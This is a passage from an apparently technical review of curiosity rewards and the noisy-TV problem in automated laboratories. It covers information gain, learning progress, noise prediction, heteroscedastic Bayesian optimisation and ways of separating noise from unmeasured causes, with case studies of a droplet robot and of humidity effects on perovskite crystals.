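With prediction-error curiosity, the robot chooses B. If the model variance starts at v and the noise variance is s, the model variance after n runs is 1/(1/v + n/s). Ten runs of B reduce the model variance from 1 to 0.47, but the expected squared error is still 9.47. B's expected squared error can never fall below 9, and A's is at most 4.04, so the robot never tries A.

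Information gain compares the two variances instead of adding them. If both kinds of uncertainty follow bell curves, the expected gain from one run is

½ ln(1 + v/s)

This gives ½ ln 101, or 2.31, for A and ½ ln(1 + 1/9), or 0.053, for B, so the robot runs A.

The robot then stays with A for a while. After n runs of a reaction, the ratio of model variance to noise variance is 1/(n + 0.01) for A and 1/(n + 9) for B, so B's ratio starts about where A's is after nine runs. After nine runs of A, another would gain 0.0526 and a first run of B would gain 0.0527, so the robot runs B next and alternates between the two from then on.

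A laboratory may not want as many as nine runs of A, because a single run already cuts A's model variance from 4 to about 0.04. Information gain rewards proportional reductions, so going from 0.04 to 0.02 counts as much as going from 4 to 2. If the reward were simply the fall in variance, it would be 3.96 for the first run of A, 0.02 for the second, and 0.10 for a run of B, so the robot would switch to B after one run of A. Rewarding the fall in variance makes sense if every yield has to be accurate to within the same number of units. Information gain doesn't depend on units, so it can also be used to compare experiments that measure different things, such as a yield and a melting point.

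### The noise level has to come from somewhere

All of this assumes the robot knows both noise variances. If it wrongly used 0.04 for both reactions, one run of B would seem to cut the model variance from 1 to 0.04, although a single reading of B has a standard deviation of 3. The robot wouldn't get stuck on B, but it would be far too confident in a poor estimate. With a more flexible model, the robot might instead mistake the scatter for real structure and keep measuring nearby settings to map it.

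Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2026) note in *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation* that laboratories rarely know the noise of a process in advance, and that the noise changes between instruments, batches and operating conditions. Repeated runs can measure it, but a precise estimate takes many of them. If the noise is normally distributed, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from n runs is √(2/(n − 1)), which is 100% for 3 runs, 47% for 10 and 20% for 51. About one time in ten, three runs of B would give a variance less than a tenth of the true one, and the robot would treat B as a fairly reproducible reaction.

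### Rewarding progress

Learning progress needs no separate estimate of the noise, because it compares a model's errors before and after learning. Hou and colleagues built a version called Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts the next observation, and another predicts how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is

r = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now)

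If learning halves the squared error, the reward averages ln 2, or about 0.69, regardless of the initial error. On static, the two terms are equal on average, so the reward averages zero. The team proves that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, but the proof assumes that every observation is equally noisy. The noisy-TV problem arises mainly when the noise is uneven, so the experiments are more important evidence than the proof.

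The simplest experiment used pairs of handwritten digits. After a 0, the next image was always the same 0, and after a 1 it was a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both kinds of pair fell to zero within about 150 training steps. A reward that subtracts a separate prediction of the noise took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then it differed between the two kinds. A reward for images unlike earlier ones was higher for the random digits throughout.

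The team then let agents explore a three-room maze with 2,176 possible states and no outside reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed static. In another, an agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood still. Learning-progress agents visited the most states in both, averaging 1,434 with the static and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise they came second, with about 1,269 states to the leader's 1,276.

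A third test used a simulated car in a valley. The noisy version had an extra control that froze the car and returned random readings. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Difference from earlier observations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
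| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on features the agent controls | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt the learning-progress reward least, but its advantage over the disagreement reward was smaller than the variation between its own runs. Without noise, it led to less exploration than several other rewards. A laboratory whose experiments are all reproducible might therefore give up some exploration for protection it doesn't need.

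The reward could also be much less reliable in a laboratory, where an experiment often returns a single number. The error on an image is an average over thousands of pixels, so independent noise in the pixels mostly cancels out. With one number and normally distributed noise, the logarithm of the squared error has a standard deviation of about 2.2, more than three times the reward of 0.69 for halving the error. The system would need to average about 40 runs for a change of that size to be twice its standard error.

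Rewarding learning progress can also lead an agent to give up on a learnable pattern too early. If a model needs twenty examples to find a pattern, it makes no progress on the first ten, so the agent gets no more reward than it would from noise.

### A grid that is half static

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared several rewards in a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell's pattern is fixed, and neighbouring patterns are shifted copies of one another. In the other half, every visit produces a new random pattern. The agent starts on the border and takes 35,000 steps. The score is the model's final error on the learnable half.

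One curiosity reward is the model's current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain after training. A network called the critic makes this estimate, and it is trained on the model's error just after each update. The critic has to learn only how predictable a cell is, which should be easier than learning the pattern itself. Its estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise floor after 400 steps.

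| Reward | Final error, averaged over five runs |
|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Random network distillation, using the cell's position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, using the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

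A model that guesses grey for every pixel has an error of 7.07, so the prediction-error agent learned almost nothing about the learnable half. Random movement did well partly because the grid has no walls, so a wandering agent soon reaches the learnable cells.

Random network distillation resisted the static only when it used the cell's position, which isn't random. The laboratory equivalent is to reward unfamiliar recipes instead of unfamiliar results. This ignores noise without requiring repeated experiments, but it also ignores everything the results show. In this grid, the position-based reward did barely better than random movement.

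Learning progress did worse than random movement here, despite its success in Hou and colleagues' tests. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the scatter of single measurements, which Hou and colleagues reduced by predicting an average error. It may also be because the one-step version measures improvement on the same pattern that the model has just trained on, and training moves the prediction towards that pattern even if it is pure static. If each update closes 10% of the gap, a random cell with an error of 7.07 gives a reward of about 0.7 on every visit. A learnable cell gives a smaller reward once its error starts to fall. Testing the updated model on a new observation would remove this false progress, but in a laboratory that means running another experiment.

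The critic can also fail when the model is too simple to represent a pattern. The model's error then stops falling, and the critic treats the remaining error as noise. Bhaskara and Wang see this as an efficient use of a limited model, but it could steer a scientific search away from the results that show the model is inadequate.

### Disagreement among several models

Researchers have used disagreement among several models to steer simulations of moving atoms, and it can also serve as a curiosity reward. After enough runs of a noisy reaction, the models should all predict the same average, so the reward fades even though individual results still vary.

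Rewarding agents for disagreement among their models worked in a small grid but not in video games. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) gave agents an action that triggered a noisy TV. In the grid, agents rewarded for disagreement explored about as well with the TV as without it. In Mario and Space Invaders, where the TV showed random photographs, they got trapped by it. Agents in Mario did even worse when the TV showed random pixels. The team suggests that the method fails when the TV shows too many different images, presumably because the models never see enough of them to agree.

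Such models also often converge on the same outputs too early, as Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) note in *Curiosity in Hindsight*. The reward then disappears, even though the models may all still be wrong. This could easily happen in a laboratory if every model is built on the same false assumption, such as that yield changes smoothly with temperature.

Disagreement does have one practical advantage for laboratories. Its main cost is training extra models, which takes computing time but no extra experiments.

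### Predicting the noise separately

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a network with two outputs: a prediction of the next observation and a prediction of its noise variance. The reward is

(squared error) − η × (predicted noise variance)

where η sets the strength of the correction. If η is 1 and the network correctly predicts a variance of 9 for reaction B, the average reward after ten runs is 9.47 − 9 = 0.47. But this small difference between two large numbers is easily spoiled. If the predicted variance is 20% too low, the reward is 2.27. A single run of reaction A cuts A's reward to about 0.04, so the robot would keep going back to B. If the predicted variance is 20% too high, B's reward is −1.33, and the robot would avoid it even if it had something to learn there.

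The network can also count errors that more learning would fix as noise, because training pushes its predicted variance towards the size of its errors, whatever causes them. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may subtract more than noise. They also warn that its variance estimates can be unreliable for situations unlike the training data, which are the situations a curious agent looks for.

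The method nevertheless worked in the grid and in both video games. It also helped with a natural source of noise in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves a maze and comes back. A curious agent kept driving in and out and dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. The same agent stopped doing this when the team added noise prediction.

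The results depended heavily on the settings. One setting controls how readily the network attributes errors to noise. In the grid with the TV, agents reached 92 new states when it was 0.1 and only 5 when it was 1. In Mario, the combination of settings that took the agent furthest without the TV (a distance of 1,092) did worst with it (451). Researchers can try many settings in a game, but in a laboratory, testing just one could use up a whole experimental budget.

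### Removing chance in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues illustrate their approach with a bet on a hidden die. A player bets on 6 and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but afterwards the player can work out that the die must have shown a number from 1 to 5. Given that fact, the rules imply the loss, so the player has nothing to learn from it.

Their software does something similar after each step. One network takes the outcome as input and produces a summary of the chance involved. A second network then reconstructs the outcome from the starting situation, the action and this summary. The agent earns a reward if the reconstruction is poor.

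If the summary is just a copy of the outcome, the reconstruction is always perfect and the agent is never curious. To prevent this, the reward has another part, which increases if the summary depends on the situation or the action. The roll of a fair die doesn't depend on the bet, so including the roll in the summary doesn't increase this part of the reward, but copying the outcome does.

The method can separate chance from ignorance, but only with enough runs to show how much results vary by chance. Crystal nucleation is an example. If waiting times are exponential, each one is the average wait at that setting multiplied by a random "luck" factor that averages 1. Suppose the software predicts an average wait of 2 hours at a new temperature when the true average is 4. The luck factors it calculates there will average 2, which reveals that its model is wrong. But a single factor of 2 or more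 occurs 14% of the time even when the model is right. With 25 vials, an average of 2 would be five standard errors above the expected value of 1.

Jarrett and colleagues report that their method achieved the best exploration results then known on the version of Montezuma's Revenge in which the controller sometimes repeats the previous action. It also kept its performance in the version without this randomness.

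### Choosing which data to label

Active learning, in which software picks the examples that people should label, involves a similar choice. In *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions*, Khosla, Chew and colleagues (2022) tested active learning methods on photographs of house numbers, making 80% of the available examples noisy. The noisy examples all had random labels, and ranged from plain black images in the easiest case to real photographs of one digit in the hardest. Each method started with 2,000 labelled examples and chose 1,000 more in each of ten rounds.

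| Which examples the software chose | Accuracy with noisy black images | Accuracy with noisy photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.4% | 53.9% |
| Those it was least confident about | 75.8% | 30.0% |
| Those with the highest estimated information gain | 84.7% | 43.1% |
| Those least like the examples already chosen | 87.0% | 65.5% |

In both cases, choosing the least certain examples did worse than choosing at random, because the software mostly selected examples with random labels. The curious search of stored microscope data did the same when researchers added noise.

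Information gain beat random choice with the black images but lost to it with the photographs. The formula in the two-reaction example would have ignored the noise, but it uses exact variances. The software had to estimate the gain with a neural network, and a poor estimate can make a reward fail even if it resists noise in theory.

Rewarding variety worked best because the noisy samples resembled one another, so the software needed only a few of them. This advantage would disappear if there were many noisy samples that looked different from one another. It could even become a disadvantage if the software measured variety in the results, where noise counts as variety.

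### Noise that depends on the conditions

Laboratories usually choose experiments with Bayesian optimisation, which combines a surrogate model with an acquisition function. *Achieving Robustness to Aleatoric Uncertainty with Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation* (Griffiths, Aldrick and colleagues, 2019) adds a second surrogate model that predicts the noise at each setting. The software fits the first model to the results and the second to the size of the first model's errors. It then refits the first model, giving noisy points less weight, and repeats the cycle ten times.

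One of their acquisition functions multiplies the expected improvement by

1 − γ√s/√(v + γ²s)

where v is again the model variance, s is the predicted noise variance and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ = 1, this factor equals 1 minus e raised to minus the information gain. It is 0.90 for reaction A and 0.05 for reaction B, so a promising result at B would have to look about 18 times as promising to win.

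On two mathematical test functions and two scientific datasets, these methods beat random sampling and versions that assumed constant noise. However, Griffiths and colleagues penalized noise in the final score. That makes sense for a manufacturer who needs a material to turn out the same every time, but a scientist might want to study a reaction because it is erratic.

Most tests of curious agents don't distinguish ignoring noise from avoiding it, because the noisy action has no other use. *CIG* describes an exception, a puzzle in which one button triggers a meaningless colour change but is also part of the solution. An agent that avoided the button altogether could not explore every combination.

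Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, report that most materials studies still assume that noise is the same under all conditions. The exceptions they describe include searches that used X-ray scattering and piezoresponse force microscopy. They also give good reasons to expect noise to vary. For example, a furnace's temperature may fluctuate more when the furnace is hotter, so results vary more from run to run.

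Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that, without repeats or other information about the noise, a flexible noise model can fail to separate noise from real changes in the material, and can become unstable or give misleading uncertainties. A constant noise level may then be safer. They also mention that some searches exclude conditions the laboratory has already tested. This stops a robot from repeating one noisy recipe forever, but it also prevents the repeats that would reveal the noise.

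Bloor and colleagues estimate the noise without exact repeats by comparing each result with a prediction based on all the others. They tested this method on five simulated control problems, including a chemical reactor. The method's final score on the reactor was 0.059, against 0.007 for a version with one carefully tuned noise level. Across all five problems, it came about as close to the best known results in 300 runs as the strongest rival did in 2,000. These results show that software can estimate uneven noise in relatively few runs, but they don't test a curious search, because the method was maximising an outside reward.

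In one of their smaller tests, the process was almost free of noise but had a sharp step in its outcome. The software kept misplacing the step slightly, which produced large errors on either side, so it gave those points a high noise variance. This improved its predictions beyond the step but worsened them in the region containing it. A curiosity-driven search with the same noise model might stop investigating a sudden change, such as a crystal changing structure at a certain temperature, just after finding it.

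### What a laboratory can afford

Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a search for fast carbon nanotube growth that varied four settings over about 100 experiments, and another that produced high-quality strontium titanate films after 44 runs. Curiosity rewards tested in simulation have needed many more steps. In the half-static grid, the critic took 400 steps just to learn the noise level of the random cells, and the model's error took 13,400 steps to fall below 3. At ten minutes per experiment, the full 35,000 steps would take about eight months. Learning Progress Monitoring needed up to 20 million steps to score in Montezuma's Revenge.

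These figures probably overstate how much data a laboratory would need. The game agents had to learn from raw images, whereas a chemist's model might have only four inputs and one output, and can start with known chemistry. Such a model can learn much more from each experiment, but it still needs extra experiments to measure scatter.

Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments on 20 recipes. Running each recipe three times uses 60 of them and estimates each noise variance with a standard error of 100%. Running each recipe twice uses only 40, and combining the results reduces the standard error to 32% if all 20 recipes are equally noisy. But the combined estimate cannot show differences in noise between recipes, which the laboratory was looking for. A compromise is to combine only recipes that should have similar noise, such as those that use the same furnace temperature.

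Whether the repeats are worthwhile depends on how much the noise varies between recipes. If one recipe behaves like reaction B and the others like A, a prediction-error search could use all its experiments on that recipe, so 40 repeats would be a small effort to guard against this. If all 20 recipes are equally reproducible, the repeats add little except more precise averages.

### People and randomness

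People may also be susceptible to the noisy-TV problem. Hou and colleagues based their reward on a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people monitor their learning progress as they explore. Someone who relied only on learning progress would soon get bored with static.

In *The curse of optimism*, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2022) had people search for rewards in an environment with a highly random region that contained none. Participants kept returning to that region, especially if they were optimistic about finding other rewards. A model that seeks novelty fitted their choices better than one that seeks information gain.

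Attraction to novelty can explain this behaviour without any attraction to prediction error, because a random region with many possible outcomes keeps showing people something they haven't seen. A scientist supervising a curiosity-driven laboratory might also be drawn to novelty, and so be slow to stop a search when noise keeps producing results that look new.

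## How can a laboratory tell noise from an unmeasured cause?

A laboratory can't prove that scatter in its results is pure noise, but it can test likely causes one at a time and treat what remains as noise for now. Chemists using robots have traced odd results to room temperature in one project and to tiny amounts of water in another. In the first project, a curiosity-driven search produced the odd results, but people worked out the reason.

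### Why ignoring noise can hide a discovery

A system that learns to ignore unpredictable results will also ignore effects whose cause it doesn't record. Let y be the result, x the settings the software knows about, and c an unmeasured cause. The scatter at fixed settings is then

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, c)] + Var(E[y | x, c])

The first term is the scatter that would remain if the laboratory knew c. The second is the scatter that c causes.

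Suppose a droplet moves at 6 mm per second on warm days and 2 mm per second on cool days, half the days are warm, and measurement noise has a variance of 0.25. If the laboratory doesn't measure temperature, the variance in the droplet's speed is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. Accounting for temperature reduces it to 0.25, so temperature causes 94% of the apparent noise.

Neither a reward that subtracts the expected noise nor prediction-error curiosity would lead the system to measure temperature. The first would subtract all 4.25 and lead the system away from this recipe. The second would keep it running the recipe, but the system's model would never improve because temperature isn't one of its inputs.

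### The droplet robot

Oil droplets in soapy water can move, divide and merge, and some chemists use them as simple models of living cells. *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior* (Grizou, Points et al., 2020) describes a robot at the University of Glasgow that experiments on such droplets. The robot mixes four oils (octanoic acid, diethyl phthalate, octanol and pentanol), puts four droplets of the mixture in a dish and films them for 90 seconds. Software measures the droplets' average speed and average number, which rises when they divide. The robot can run about 300 experiments a day.

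The robot used goal exploration, not prediction-error curiosity, so the study doesn't test the noisy-TV problem. The search worked much like the searches in the simulated oscillators and Lenia, with random targets for the speed and number of droplets. But the software fitted a model to the run's earlier results and tested the recipe most likely to hit the target according to that model, instead of altering the closest earlier recipe. Many targets were physically impossible, but aiming for them still produced varied results.

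The team ran this search three times, with 1,000 experiments in each run, and expected roughly the same range of behaviour each time. But in the third run, no droplets moved faster than 5 mm per second. The team checked for changes in the chemicals, robot, tracking software and experimental conditions, and concluded that room temperature was the "most probable factor". Nobody had recorded or controlled it in these runs or in earlier work on the same droplets.

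The team then ran the curious search and a random search three times each at two controlled temperatures. The table gives averages over the three runs. An experiment counts as active if its droplets moved faster than 3 mm per second.

| | Goal exploration | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the outcome space covered at 27.0°C | 73.4% | 22.5% |
| Active experiments at 27.0°C | 395 | 28.7 |
| Active experiments at 22.6°C | 93 | 19.3 |

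Cooling the room by 4.4°C reduced the number of active experiments in the curious search by about three quarters. The random search showed no statistically significant difference, probably because most of its recipes produced slow droplets at either temperature.

The droplets responded very consistently to temperature. Software could estimate the room's temperature from a video of a known recipe, typically to within about 0.7°C. In longer experiments with one recipe, the droplets sped up twice, and both bursts came earlier and were faster in a warmer room. The team linked the first burst to pentanol dissolving and the second mainly to the chemical breakdown of diethyl phthalate, both of which happen faster at higher temperatures.

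Grizou and colleagues argue that only the curious search could have revealed the effect, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The random search found a third fewer active experiments in the cooler room, and three runs at each temperature are too few to show that this was chance. Repeating one sensitive recipe every day and recording the temperature would also have revealed the effect, with much less work. But the team would have needed to know which recipes were sensitive, and the curious search was much better at finding those.

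The software could not have detected the anomaly itself, because each run started with no data from earlier runs to compare against. Even with that data, it would have had no temperature readings that could explain the difference.

### Traces of water in perovskite crystals

Halide perovskites are crystals used in experimental solar cells. Nega, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Using automated serendipity*, analysed 8,470 attempts by a robotic system to grow lead iodide perovskites over 20 months. Crystals formed at different rates depending on the laboratory's humidity.

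That was only a correlation, and other things probably changed with the humidity over the 20 months, such as the room temperature or the age of the chemicals. The team therefore ran another 1,296 experiments in which the robot added small amounts of water. The water made crystals more likely to form in two of the compounds (4-methoxyphenylammonium and isopropylammonium lead iodide) and less likely in two others (dimethylammonium and acetamidinium lead iodide).

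Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average. Suppose water raises the success rate from 30% to 50% for half of the compounds and lowers it from 50% to 30% for the rest. The overall rate is 40% with or without water, so a test on all the results together would show no effect. The laboratory has to look at each compound separately.

*Automating Discovery* (AIChE, 2021), the abstract of a talk on the same robotic project, describes the general method. Statistical analysis of past experiments identifies poorly controlled conditions that may matter, and deliberate experiments then test each one. The method depends on conditions varying by accident. *In Pursuit of the Exceptional* (Schrier, Norquist and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends "limited sloppiness", a principle from the biologist Max Delbrück. A laboratory can let temperature and humidity vary a little, as long as it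 records everything that happened.

Schrier and colleagues also point out that running more experiments in less time reduces such accidental variation. That makes results more consistent but could hide an effect like this one. At the droplet robot's pace, 8,470 experiments would take four weeks, and the humidity might not change enough in that time to reveal its effect.

Once a laboratory knows that humidity matters, it can treat humidity as another setting. *AI-driven robot enables synthesis-property relation prediction for metal halide perovskites* describes a robot that could make films of similar quality at any relative humidity from 5% to 25% by changing when it added a liquid that triggers crystallisation.

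### An agent that could see its noise floor

Software can also get a warning that its model is missing something. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares automated research to fuzz testing, in which a program feeds altered inputs to other software to find bugs. Most inputs reveal no bug, so the fuzzer also tracks which parts of the software each input reaches and uses this to choose the next one. The paper argues that research agents need a similar signal of progress between discoveries, and cites the noisy TV as an example of how such a signal can fail.

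The idea was tested on *DiscoverPhysics*, a benchmark from Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) with 22 simulated worlds that have unfamiliar laws of physics. An agent places particles, receives noisy measurements of their motion, and then submits a law as code with an explanation in words. The strongest models in the original tests consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure. According to *EvoSCM* (2026), one of these worlds has three hidden kinds of particle, which differ in how they attract and repel. A particle's kind is an unmeasured cause, because the agent doesn't know that different kinds exist.

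He and colleagues first replayed 31 old runs and found two kinds of failure. In one, an agent submitted a law that was 3.7 standard deviations away from its own data. In the other, an agent tested such a narrow range of conditions that a wrong law fitted all of its data.

They then added a display with two readings. The first shows how far the current law is from the data, in units of the noise, and the second shows the range of each setting that the agent has tried. The agent saw the display after every experiment and had to respond to it in a sentence before continuing.

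He and colleagues compared two runs of the same agent in the three-species world, one with the display and one without. The agent fitted twelve laws in each run. Without the display, its loss (a measure of how badly a law fits the agent's own data) was always more than twenty times the noise floor the agent had measured. The submitted law predicted the motion well enough to pass that part of the benchmark, but its explanation scored only 0.4 out of 1.

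With the display, the loss at first stopped falling at the same level. In the fourth round, the agent wrote that the misfit was far above the noise, so it would test whether there were different kinds of particles instead of collecting more of the same data. It then gave each species its own strength, and the loss fell from 19.6 to about twice the noise floor. In its final law, the agent identified the three species, with strengths in the ratio 1 : 3 : −2, and its explanation scored 1.0. The law's error in predicting the motion was 90 times smaller than in the other run.

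He and colleagues rightly call this "an existence proof, not an evaluation", because agents often fail on one attempt and succeed on another with the same set-up. Wiemann and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 26% of the worlds on a single attempt, but half of them when it had five. The agent gave the size of the misfit as its reason for changing course, which is better evidence that the display helped.

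Requiring the agent to respond to the readings probably mattered too. When the same readings appeared at the top of the prompt, the agent never mentioned them in an entire run. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that agents failed to use evidence they had gathered in 68% of the runs it examined. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports that agents usually come across the evidence that would settle a question but often don't act on it.

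The display worked partly because the simulation gave a reliable noise floor. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, notes that each world's hidden law is fixed and only the measurement noise changes between runs. Repeated runs of an experiment therefore differ only because of noise, and the missing structure shows up as error above the floor.

A laboratory might miss an unmeasured cause if its noise estimate includes that cause's effects. If the droplet team had estimated the noise by repeating the invented recipe on warm and cool days, the noise floor would have been 4.25. A model that ignored temperature would have reached that floor exactly, and a display like this one would not have revealed the missing variable.

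### A procedure for separating the two

These cases suggest a procedure. It relies on residuals, which are the differences between the actual results and the model's predictions.

| Step | What it costs | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some experiments, both back to back and days apart | Experiments that could have tested something new | A cause that stayed constant throughout |
| Randomise the order | Extra time to change settings, and a slower response to new results | A cause that adds scatter to every setting |
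| Log the conditions | Sensors and storage, but almost no experiments | Anything that nobody thought to measure |
| Test whether the residuals correlate with the log | Little except computing, but it needs many results | Coincidences, and effects that cancel out |
| Change one condition deliberately | From a few experiments to thousands | Effects that depend on a second condition |
| Treat the rest as noise for now | Possibly a missed discovery | Any cause that escaped the earlier steps |

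### Repeats, order and records

Repeats in quick succession can miss slow changes such as instrument drift, so some should be days apart. In the invented droplet example, the variance across repeats would rise from 0.25 to 4.25 if they were spread over several days, which would reveal that something changes between days without identifying it. A robot could repeat five reference recipes ten times each, which would take up 5% of a 1,000-experiment run.

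A few repeats give only a rough estimate of the noise floor. Liu, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Effects of Simultaneous Environmental Variables on Perovskite Synthesis*, made eight solar cells under the same conditions. The cells' efficiency averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points. If the variation follows a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.71 points. One experienced researcher made all the films, with powders from a single batch, so a laboratory with several people and several batches would probably see more scatter.

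Repeating every experiment this way isn't practical. The robot in *AI-driven robotic chemist for autonomous synthesis of organic molecules* ran three reactions 12 times each, with yields that varied by less than 5%. Measuring the noise of just three reactions therefore took 36 experiments. *Examination of Replicate Syntheses of Metal Organic Frameworks* recommends that automated laboratories make several independent samples when they calibrate their equipment and whenever a search finds an interesting material, but notes that this may be impractical for every candidate in a large screen. In a curiosity-driven search, the most surprising results should be repeated first, since they are more likely to be flukes.

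Randomising the order of experiments keeps the effect of a hidden cause from looking like the effect of a setting. Suppose a robot tests all its pentanol-rich recipes in the afternoon, when a warmer room makes droplets move 2 mm per second faster. The pentanol would then appear to cause the extra speed. If the robot tested the recipes in random order, the warmth would affect them all equally on average, so it would add scatter but no bias.

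Room temperature can vary enough to cause this problem. *The open field assay is influenced by room temperature*, a study of animal behaviour, found that the temperature in a laboratory varied over the day, the week and the season. In winter, a laboratory in another building was more than 4°C warmer, a difference about as large as the one that removed most of the active droplets in Glasgow.

A curiosity-driven search can't randomise the order of all its experiments, because it uses the results so far to choose each one. It can choose experiments in batches of 20 and run each batch in random order, though it then learns from new results less often. It can also run the reference recipes at random times.

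Logging is the easiest step. Besides temperature and humidity, the log should include the time (to reveal drift), the batch of each chemical, and which pump or dish the robot used. The laboratory should also monitor its robots. *Construction of a Calibration Curve for Lycopene on a Liquid-Handling Platform* reports that automation largely removes the influence of human operators but introduces new kinds of error.

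### Looking for the cause, then testing it

If a logged condition has a correlation of r with the residuals, it accounts for a fraction r² of their variance. In the invented droplet example, r would be about 0.97, which would be obvious from a dozen results. Weaker effects need more data, because chance produces correlations of roughly 1/√n in n results. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 with 50 results, or about 0.06 with 1,000.

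Like AutoDiscovery's many hypotheses, a long log produces false leads, about one for every 20 irrelevant conditions tested at the 5% level. If two conditions change together, as when humid days are also warm, the log may not show which one matters.

A laboratory can usually tell the two apart by deliberately changing a condition and comparing the results. It needs about 16s²/d² runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two conditions, where s is the standard deviation of the results within each. If d equals s, that is 16 runs per condition, or 32 in total. If d is half of s, the total is 128.

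Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a crystal forms, also need many experiments. For each compound, detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 50% takes about 93 attempts with added water and 93 without. This helps explain why Nega and colleagues ran more than a thousand experiments. The Glasgow team's twelve controlled runs took 12,000 experiments, or about 40 days at the robot's usual pace, though these runs also compared the two search methods.

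A laboratory that changes only one condition can still miss an effect that depends on another. Liu and colleagues found signs that solvent vapour made solar cells less efficient only when the air was humid. A test in dry air would have missed this effect. Testing every combination would avoid the problem, but five conditions with two levels each require 32 tests, before any repeats.

Changing only one thing can also be hard. Heating a room lowers its relative humidity even if the amount of water in the air stays the same, so Liu and colleagues controlled the absolute amount of water vapour.

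### When to stop looking

At some point, the laboratory has to treat the remaining scatter as noise, for example after a fixed number of experiments on one recipe. The software can then use that scatter as its noise floor and flag the recipe for a person to check. Schrier and colleagues think such flags are often sufficient, as long as they are rare. At 300 experiments a day, a chemist would have six results to check if the software flagged 2% of them, and 60 if it flagged 20%.

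A decision to treat variation as noise should be easy to reverse. In the crazy clock reactions, the random timing looked like a property of the chemistry until a much better mixer removed it, and nobody could have predicted that from a log of stirring speeds. If the laboratory keeps its raw results, its log and some of its samples, it can re-examine the variation when someone suggests a new cause or installs a new sensor. It should also keep running the reference recipes, because a sudden change in their results would mean the old noise floor no longer applies.
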